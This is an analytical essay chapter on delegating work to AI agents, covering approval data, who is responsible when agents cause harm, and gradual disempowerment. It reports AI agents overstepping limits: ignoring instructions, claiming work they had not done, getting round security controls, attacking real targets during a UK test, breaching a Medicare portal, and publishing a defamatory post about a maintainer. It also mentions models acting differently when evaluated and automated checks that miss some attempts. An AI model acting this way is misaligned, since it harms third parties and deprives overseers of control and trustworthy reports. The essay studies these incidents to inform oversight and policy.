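The most detailed data on how much freedom people give agents come from Anthropic, which sells such agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and other firms' use of its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

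Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they still supervised the agent, but had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. This is plausible, though some increase was likely in any case, since people who no longer stop a bad action at the approval stage have to interrupt it later.

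Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents built on its models. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed the results afterwards.

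People can approve a step without checking it, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more requests. A separate program that checks each action before it happens blocked 89% of the same commands.

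Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught only six that the program missed. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the program alone. If people refused at the same rate as the testers in the chain of fifty hand-overs, human approval at each one would raise the chance of keeping to the mandate only from 0.36 to 0.42.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the manager would. They also knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful. The company made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

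Users were more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. The plans may have been worse, or more a matter of taste. Still, the manager would probably do better to study one negotiating plan in September than to approve 60 emails one at a time.

### Where agents overstep

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written in eight communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 reports of an agent doing delegated work in a way its user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 types, some of which directly concern the limits of a mandate.

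| What users reported | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the plan it was following | 11.5% |
| It claimed to have done something it had not done | 10.3% |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It got round a security control | 1.3% |
| It asked for permission it did not need | 1.2% |
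| It gave other agents work or powers without authority | 0.6% |

These are shares of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. Most of the posts came from programmers. People write about what annoys them, and they cannot report problems they have not noticed.

Mittal and colleagues showed failure scenarios to 73 regular users of agents to find out which ones they had experienced, with 14 to 17 people seeing each type of failure. Fifteen of 17 had encountered an agent that gave in to the user against the evidence, and five of 17 had encountered one that got round a security control. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Across the 23 types, participants thought that more serious failures would be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These were impressions, and people who had experienced a failure rated it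 as less serious and easier to notice than people who were imagining it. Still, users can see a flattering reply on the screen, but they may see no sign that an agent has disabled a security control.

When Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would prevent the problem from happening again, the most common answer was to give the agent better instructions. This takes little effort, but it works only if the agent follows them, and ignored instructions were among the most frequent complaints. Removing a permission does not depend on the agent's compliance. One participant had started to inspect the changes to his files instead of trusting the agent's summary. Likewise, the manager could read the contract the supplier received as well as the agent's account of it.

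Tests of the most capable models have found more serious departures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, gave agents a cyber security challenge. The agents had authority to act only within the challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

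According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the runs involved seven models, and the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. The agents did not break out of their test environment. The institute thought one sequence by Mythos 5 was its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm. A second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the attempts the two organisations described succeeded.

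Such tests may well exaggerate ordinary risk. The institute removed safeguards that customers normally have, and it set a task that involves attacking computers. An agent looking for one target to break into is much closer to attacking the wrong one than an agent comparing tariffs is. The average of 8% of runs also combines very different models. The results therefore don't show that the co-operative's agent will overstep in one negotiation out of twelve.

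But the filters that the institute switched off exist to prevent misuse in cyber security. They are not meant to block a promise or a payment, which is how a heating agent would exceed its mandate. Agents also try to exceed their instructions in ordinary work. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed inside the company, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site. When a user asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped both attempts. Anthropic chose these examples to advertise the check and does not say how common such attempts are. But nobody had removed any safeguards, and in both cases the agent was trying to finish its task.

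The objection is correct that the ordinary risk depends on both how often an agent tries to exceed its mandate and how often the controls miss the attempt. Tests without safeguards measure only the attempts, and do so in an extreme setting. As an invented example, suppose an agent attempts something outside its mandate once in 1,000 actions, and a check misses 11% of these attempts. About one action in 9,000 would then exceed the mandate undetected. If the agent takes 300 actions a day, that happens about once a month, which might be tolerable if it controls radiators but not if it handles contracts.

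### Evidence for a wider mandate

Suppose the agent completes 300 test negotiations without exceeding its mandate. If the tests are independent of one another and resemble real negotiations, the members can be 95% confident that the agent oversteps less than about 1% of the time, because an agent that overstepped 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, as the chain of fifty required, they would need about 3,000 tests without a breach. The co-operative could not run that many simulations itself, so it would have to rely on the developer, who could, or preferably on an independent tester.

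The tests also need to include situations in which overstepping would help the agent finish the job, because three thousand easy negotiations would reveal little about how it behaves when its limits get in the way. For example, the cheapest acceptable offer might be 61,000 euros, or the bank might reject a payment an hour before a deadline. Both the institute's incidents and Anthropic's examples arose while agents were trying to complete a task.

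Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models could detect that they were being evaluated, and other work in which models adjusted their behaviour during evaluations. Evidence from real use is therefore stronger than even a good record in difficult tests, and it is safest to gather it in tasks that people can check and undo. The records should come from a source other than the agent, such as the bank or the suppliers, because agents sometimes report work they have not done.

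The board also needs evidence about whether its own checks work. It could copy Anthropic's experiment by putting a draft contract with a bad clause in the manager's pile a few times a year and counting how many he catches. If he misses most of them, his approval is no reason to give the agent more freedom.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which a particular agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. A change to the model, the tools or the setting could invalidate the certificate, which is sensible because an update can make last year's record irrelevant. Their proposed test for the level is less convincing. It starts an agent without any help and adds human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how little help the agent needs, and an agent could score very well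 by ignoring its limits. A certificate would be more useful to the members if it also stated how often the agent had overstepped its limits, and under what pressure.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in use, so the practical choice is among the lower levels. On the present evidence, the members could reasonably let the agent collect and compare offers, and adjust the radiators within a set range. They could also let it sign a one-year contract if the supplier's computer and the bank both enforced the limits. But the manager should personally send any email that mentions a price or a date, and there should be few enough of these that he still reads them.

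## Who answers for what a delegated system does

Suppose the co-operative's AI agent, bargaining for a lower price, emails a supplier the false claim that a rival firm is about to go bankrupt. Nobody asked the agent to say this, and the rival loses customers. The rival's owners will want someone to explain what happened, someone to blame and someone to pay, and these may be different parties. An insurer can pay without having done anything wrong, and the developer may be better able to explain the email than the manager, who let it go out unread.

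### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that in such cases there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), was concerned with machines that go on learning while people use them. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could answer for the deaths. Their arguments share four steps:

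1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
2. The makers and users of a learning system can do neither, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on what they wrote.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the killing. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, and accepting a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. Calling this a gap assumes that somebody ought to answer for the harm. A lightning strike leaves no such gap, because hardly anyone thinks that somebody should answer for it.

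The claim that responsibility requires foresight is plausible only if foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, as it is on the instrument view. It is enough that the manager should have known that AI agents sometimes make things up and that nobody was reading this one's emails, even if he did not foresee a lie about a bankruptcy. He also has some control over the agent without controlling every word it writes, since he decides whether it has an email account.

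The claim about learning systems fits Matthias's machines better than it fits most current AI agents. Developers usually train a language model and then leave it unchanged until the next version, so they can test the same model they sell, though not in every situation where it will be used. People can also foresee more as incidents become public. In 2024 a manager might have been genuinely surprised if an agent attacked strangers' computers to finish a task, but he would find that hard to claim after the incidents of summer 2026.

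A more serious difficulty is that no one person may know enough to foresee such an email. The developer knows how often the model's output contains invented facts but has never heard of the co-operative, while the manager knows which firms are bidding but not how common such inventions are. Both could truthfully say they did not expect this email. But the developer could have warned its customers and the manager could have asked, so they may have to answer for their ignorance.

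Sparrow ruled out the machine because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and he thought nobody could punish a machine that cannot suffer. This part of the argument seems right for current systems, for the reasons supporters of the instrument view give.

The argument therefore fails for most harms, but not all. Even if the developer tested the model well and published its weaknesses, and the manager followed the advice and checked a sensible share of the emails, the agent might still do something that neither of them had reason to expect. Careful employers can be unlucky with human staff too, but a human negotiator who spread the rumour could be blamed for lying, whereas there may be no liar to blame when the agent sends the supplier the same sentence.

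### Who answers on each view

If the system is an instrument, the co-operative answers to the rival whether or not the manager read the email, much as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot. This is simple for the rival, who only needs to find out who was using the tool. The co-operative can then try to recover the money from the developer. But someone who has to pay for a tool's effects may have done little to deserve blame for them.

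If people and systems act as a group, the organisation answers for what they do. This works well when each person acted reasonably. The treasurer may have bought an agent with good reviews, and the secretary may have assumed that the manager was reading its emails, while the manager assumed that the software checked its own facts. None of these is a terrible mistake, but the co-operative sent out hundreds of unchecked messages, and people can fairly criticise it for that. All 40 households then bear the cost, including any that voted against using an agent.

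Garcia-Godinez explains who answers for what a representative does, where a representative is a person or an organisation. He separates blame from the duty to compensate. The principal and the proxy share the blame for a wrongful act because each intentionally contributed to it, the principal by authorising it and the proxy by carrying it out. In his example, an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both know about the defect or ought to. Each bears full blame, just as each member of a gang that kills someone answers for the killing. Either can escape blame with a valid excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault.

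If the proxy kept to its mandate, the principal owes compensation to those harmed. If not, the proxy owes it, although the principal may also be liable for supervising the proxy badly. In the rumour case, these rules give reasonable results if the negotiator is human, but not if it is an AI agent that nobody can blame or force to pay.

| | Human negotiator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame? | The co-operative and the negotiator, unless they have an excuse | The co-operative, unless it has an excuse |
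| Who pays if the email was within the mandate? | The co-operative | The co-operative |
| Who pays if it was outside the mandate? | The negotiator, and perhaps the co-operative if it supervised him badly | Nobody, unless the co-operative supervised the agent badly |

When the co-operative has a good excuse, the negotiator is normally to blame, but if the negotiator is an AI agent, nobody is. The rule on compensation fails when the agent exceeds its mandate, which is when people most need protection. On his account, nobody can authorise what they may not do themselves, so much of an AI agent's unlawful conduct would fall outside its mandate and leave the victim without compensation.

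A supporter of Garcia-Godinez's account could look for another proxy behind the software. In his data-protection example, the IT company that installed the AI system has to pay compensation. Similarly, the co-operative could claim against the company that supplies its agent, if the contract allows it. The supporter could instead treat the agent like a dog. A dog cannot be a proxy either, but Garcia-Godinez accepts that its owner may have to pay for the damage it does, simply because they own it. Under a rule like that, the rival would get its money regardless of the mandate's terms. But the rule would also remove most of the difference between the representative view and the instrument view, at least for the victim.

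### Blaming the person nearest the machine

People can also be blamed more than they deserve. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the people in the car, but when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice.

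The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar aftermath. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but she had not made the decision to rely on the driver instead of the software for emergency braking.

The manager risks becoming a crumple zone if he has to approve 60 emails a day. The board would have his approval of the email about the bankruptcy on file, but Anthropic's test of human approval suggests that this would be poor evidence that he controlled what the agent wrote. Before blaming him, the board should ask who decided that one person could check so many messages.

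### Control that makes someone answerable

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for genuine control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions are traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

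Neither condition requires anyone to approve each step. Suppose the members would not want to win a discount by lying. An agent that leaves out claims it cannot support satisfies the tracking condition in this respect, even if no one supervises its bargaining. An agent that will write anything that might lower the price fails it, even if someone must approve each email.

Tracing is harder for the co-operative to satisfy, because it requires one person who both understands the agent and recognises their own responsibility for it. The manager knows that people will hold him responsible, but he may not understand the agent. An engineer at the developer understands it, but may never have imagined answering to a heating company in another country. The board could train the manager or limit the agent to tasks that he understands well enough to answer for.

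The conditions are most useful before anything has gone wrong. If nobody satisfied the tracing condition when the agent sent the email, that can't be fixed afterwards. But someone decided to put the agent to work without such a person, and we can criticize that decision as we would any other.

### Cheating through machines, and whom people blame

A person who wants to avoid blame might find a responsibility gap convenient. In the die-rolling experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people earned more for reporting higher rolls. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them, about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for it were honest, compared with at most 16% of those who only set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People who chose the machine's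 training data fell in between. The pattern was similar whether people had to delegate or chose to.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings to the prompts reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The sums were small, and newer models have since replaced those tested and may refuse more often. Even so, a human proxy who refuses to cheat protects other people from the principal, and delegating to software may remove that protection.

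Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied whom people blame after an AI system causes harm. British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts after an exchange with its user. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were each to blame, how much each had caused the losses, and how well each could have foreseen them. A different group of more than 50 people read each version of the story.

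| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the story describes the AI as a language model and a tool that acts on its plans | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

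Participants blamed users much less when the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well did not reduce the blame further. In the last row, the user does exactly what he does in the second row but gets little more than half as much blame, apparently because the story divides the machine into two parts. This is rather worrying, because a company could exploit it by describing its system as a long chain of components. The two rows come from separate experiments with different participants, but the difference in blame is large.

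Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. That person got about 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI got for the same choice. In another version, they added a developer who had skipped safety tests. People saw the developer and the AI as about equal causes, and the user as less of one. So even people who blame a machine still look for a human to hold responsible. These reactions to a short story do not show who deserves the blame, but they may still matter in court, because judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a loss.

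Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people cheat most when they need only set a goal, and that others may then blame them less. The comparison is loose, because Carro and Lagnado's user had asked for nothing dishonest and so deserved some leniency, whereas participants who set the machine to pursue profit probably knew roughly what it would do. Observers can have difficulty telling these two kinds of user apart.

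### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, as Willison recounts, the account crabby-rathbun submitted a minor performance improvement that was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The AI agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

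At first nobody knew who ran the agent, and when the operator came forward later that month, they stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source software. The Decoder adds that the operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces part of Shambaugh's own account, says the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

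If the operator's story is true, the accusation may have come as a surprise. But giving an agent its own accounts and letting it publish posts that no one has read creates an obvious risk that it will publish something harmful about someone. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why. Since the operator could have switched it off, any claim to have lacked control is weak. Under Garcia-Godinez's rule about compensation, the duty to compensate Shambaugh would fall on the software, because attacking a stranger is outside a mandate to contribute code. This is a good reason not to apply that rule to software.

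The story may also be false, and the operator may have asked for the post. In that case a person used a tool to attack Shambaugh, and there is no gap in responsibility. Anyone who wants to defame a stranger could tell the same story afterwards, and only reliable records of the instructions could refute it. Somebody was probably answerable from the start, but Shambaugh's immediate problem was that he had no way of finding out who.

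### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

The Australian case is different because one company built the agent, gave it its task and ran it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

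OpenAI said that in the breach its model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", according to Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that he began by apologising for models that had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and promised closer monitoring of new models during training.

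OpenAI denied having authorised the act but still answered for it, and rightly, because lack of authorisation is a weak excuse here. The breach happened during internal training and evaluation. A company evaluates a model partly because it does not yet know what the model will do, which is a reason to keep the model away from other people's computers. OpenAI can be at fault for letting the agent try even if it did not foresee that the agent would choose Medicare.

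Much of the criticism concerned what people did next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the committee the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and admitted that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A learning system is not to blame for this delay, because people decided when to write and where to send the email.

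Legal consequences have been slower to follow. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This account is second-hand, and if there was no investigation, nobody has properly tested whether a crime took place. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

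Criminal law may have a gap here, because hacking offences commonly require someone to have intended the access and known it was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did either. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

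Under a similar offence in Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. But that offence still requires a person to pay a bribe. The Australian proposal would let prosecutors concentrate on the company's precautions, even if no human had committed a crime. The proposal's effect depends largely on what counts as reasonable steps, which the government has not yet settled.

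Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create a regulator and a duty to report AI breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion. Victims who do not know that anything has happened to them would probably benefit more from a duty to report than from new penalties.

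### Legal agency for a machine that is not a moral agent

Another proposal is to let the system itself bear some legal responsibility. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie considers three conventional: adult humans as moral agents, adult humans as legal agents, and companies as legal agents. Three more are contested, such as the moral agency of companies. An AI system would belong to one of the two he calls controversial, as an individual non-human with either moral or legal agency.

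Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, because moral agency depends on intentions and other inner motives. He separates legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, from legal personhood, which is only the ability to hold them. A newborn can inherit a flat in the co-operative but cannot sign a heating contract. The law already grants legal agency to companies. Legislators could therefore let an AI agent's actions have legal effects of their own without claiming that it knows right from wrong.

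Fourie says this would add a layer of accountability when nobody can adequately trace a system's action to a human decision, but should not replace the responsibility of developers, owners or deployers. He leaves open what rights such an agent would have, what should happen when it acts without authority and how anyone would enforce this.

In August, Fourie observed that nobody had attributed the unauthorised actions disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer to any particular agent. OpenAI has since apologised for the Medicare breach in its own name, and making its model a legal agent would have added little. The Matplotlib case suits Fourie's proposal better. If the law had required the agent to have a registered identity and insurance, Shambaugh could have made a claim without knowing who ran it. But that claim would have depended on the registration and insurance, which legislators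 could require without making the agent a party in law. An operator who wanted to stay hidden might also not have registered the agent.

Fourie also argues that the behaviour of such systems will be hard for people to detect. A new legal status would not help with that, since nobody can sue over a breach they have not noticed. It could make matters worse if companies used it to put risky agents behind a legal shell with no assets. In the co-operative's case, the rival would be better off with a rule that made the co-operative or its supplier pay, and required one of them to insure against that before the agent started sending emails.

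## Who may delegate when many people are affected

Insurance would compensate the rival after the agent had spread its rumour, but it would not give the rival's owners any say in whether an AI agent should be bargaining in their market. The 40 households that voted for the agent were entitled to make decisions about their own money and radiators, but not to put the rival's reputation at risk.

However, it would be absurd to give a veto to everyone a decision affects. If the co-operative moves to a cheaper supplier, the old one loses a customer, but hardly anyone thinks it should have had a vote. People accept such losses because general rules let everyone compete and forbid some methods, such as lying. Outsiders mostly get their say through whoever makes those rules. So when a delegation affects many people, it matters who makes the rules for it and whether the rule-makers may delegate too.

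### Power to make laws, but not legislators

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* of 1689 that a legislature cannot hand the power of making laws to anyone else. It holds that power only because the people agreed to obey laws made by certain persons in a certain way. Their grant was "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so citizens would not have to obey anyone the legislature appointed in its place. Locke also held that nobody can transfer more power than he has, which is close to the condition that Garcia-Godinez sets for proxies. By the same reasoning, the co-operative's board may choose a supplier, but it may not appoint the next board or let software write the house rules unless the members have agreed.

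Locke's rule still allows much delegation. He expected magistrates to apply the laws, and modern legislatures let agencies fill in details, such as how much soot a boiler may emit. Since 1928 the US Supreme Court has allowed Congress to do this if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the court has struck down laws for breaking this rule only in 1935. A government can dismiss an agency's officials and a court can question them, so a legislature that let an automated system set soot limits under such a principle would need a substitute for both checks.

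A parliament could also follow Locke's rule strictly and still lose control of the laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes politicians who ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these politicians would keep the formal authority because they would still vote, but much of the real authority would move to the systems.

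### Following instructions or using judgement

Voters who choose a representative also have to decide how much discretion to give him. In 1774 one of Bristol's members of parliament told the voters that their instructions should bind him. Edmund Burke, the other member, disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that he owed the voters hard work and should put their interest before his own, but that he also owed them his judgement. Parliament deliberates for the whole nation, he argued, and it makes no sense for people 300 miles away to settle a question before hearing the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls a representative who follows instructions a delegate, and one who relies on his own judgement a trustee.

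Suppose the city uses an AI agent to share out heat among buildings during a shortage. As a delegate, the agent would poll the residents and do what most of them wanted, even if they voted to keep their flats at 21 degrees while the care home went cold. As a trustee, it could protect the care home, which seems to support Burke's view. But Burke also objected that instructions settle a question before it is debated, and the same objection applies if the agent's developer fixed its priorities in spring, before anyone argued about the question in January. Bristol's voters could also remove Burke, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest there because he expected to lose.

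The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought citizens should keep both demands even though the two conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in her view, a representative may act on his own understanding of people's interests, while they keep the power to authorise him and hold him to account. They judge him largely by the reasons he gives for going against their wishes. On this view, the heating agent could overrule the poll as long as it published its reasons and the council had the power to replace it. The published reasons would have to be the ones that produced the decision, and that is hard to check.

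Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, also observes that Burke treated interests as objective and as belonging to nobody in particular. If Burke was right, an accurate enough system could work out the city's interest much as it forecasts next week's temperature. But residents may agree on every temperature in the city and still disagree about how cold their flats should get for the sake of the care home, and a better forecast would not settle that disagreement.

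### Ten firms that each gain and all lose

Even if every principal consents to its own delegation, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose ten firms sell heat in the city, and each gains 3 by handing its decisions to AI agents. But every firm, including the one delegating, also loses 1 from each handover, perhaps because it shrinks the pool of experienced people all ten rely on in an emergency.

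| Firms that hand over | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −42 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −63 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

A firm that delegates improves its own result by 2 whatever the other nine do, because it gains 3 and bears only 1 of the cost. If all ten delegate, each gains 3 but bears a cost of 10, so each loses 7 overall, even though no agent has disobeyed anyone.

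If all ten firms hand over, each loses 7. A firm that holds back alone loses 9, but if four hold back together while the other six go ahead, each of the four loses only 6. An agreement among only some of the firms can therefore be worth having, but somebody has to enforce it, because each of the four could still gain 2 by breaking it.

A charge of more than 2 for each hand-over would stop all ten firms. A charge of 9 would be more precise, because that is the cost each hand-over imposes on the other firms. A firm that stood to gain 15 would still go ahead, which would leave the ten firms together 5 better off. A ban would forgo that 5. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and the firms have reason to exaggerate their gains.

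The ten firms cannot settle the matter among themselves either. If each hand-over also saved their customers 8 through cheaper heat, it would produce a net gain of 1 across everyone affected. An agreement among the firms not to hand over would then be a cartel, even if it sounded responsible.

### Losing the means to object

Kulveit and colleagues think that something similar could happen to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably content. One funded by oil revenue has less need to, and one funded by taxes on AI profits might behave the same way. Firms that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind competitors that did not, and states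 would face similar pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of human influence gradual disempowerment, and they argue that it could become irreversible even if no AI system ever sought power.

The ten firms could still negotiate an agreement despite their losses, but in gradual disempowerment, each hand-over also weakens people's ability to correct it. Workers cannot strike effectively if nobody needs their work, and companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying. Some remedies only shift the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI to pay everyone an income, people become dependent on a state that is ceasing to need them.

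*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, questions whether handing over decisions is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI systems that shared their aims might do better, so keeping control could be a grave mistake. It also challenges the idea that people could not deal with the problems as they emerged. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims.

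Loyal agents would not be enough to save the ten firms, though. An agent that cared only about its own firm would recommend handing over, because doing so adds 2 whatever the others do. But very capable agents might negotiate a binding agreement that ten human managers could not. A discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the crux as whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. It gives the example of neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to commit themselves first and so prevent a settlement. The discussion leaves open which would happen.

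Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. Every feedback in them makes matters worse, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. People may even react before a technology arrives, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it is less reassuring than it might seem, because Jedlička predicts conflict and sudden turns and gives no reason to expect resistance to succeed. People also find it easier to fight a harm with a specific date and victim, such as a dismissal, than a slow loss of influence.

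### Decisions that the law keeps for people

Legislatures have restricted some delegations to automated systems. The three best-known rules differ in what they require of the human and in who can waive them.

| Rule | What it covers | What the human has to do | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone | Step in at that person's request, hear her side and reconsider | The person, by explicit consent, though she keeps the right to a human review |
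| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and be able to override or stop it | Nobody |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the system's output if the employer mainly relied on it | Workers, through a collective agreement that meets certain conditions |

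Article 22 also allows automated decisions that a contract requires or that another law authorises with safeguards. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could avoid it by adding a clerk who approves everything. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

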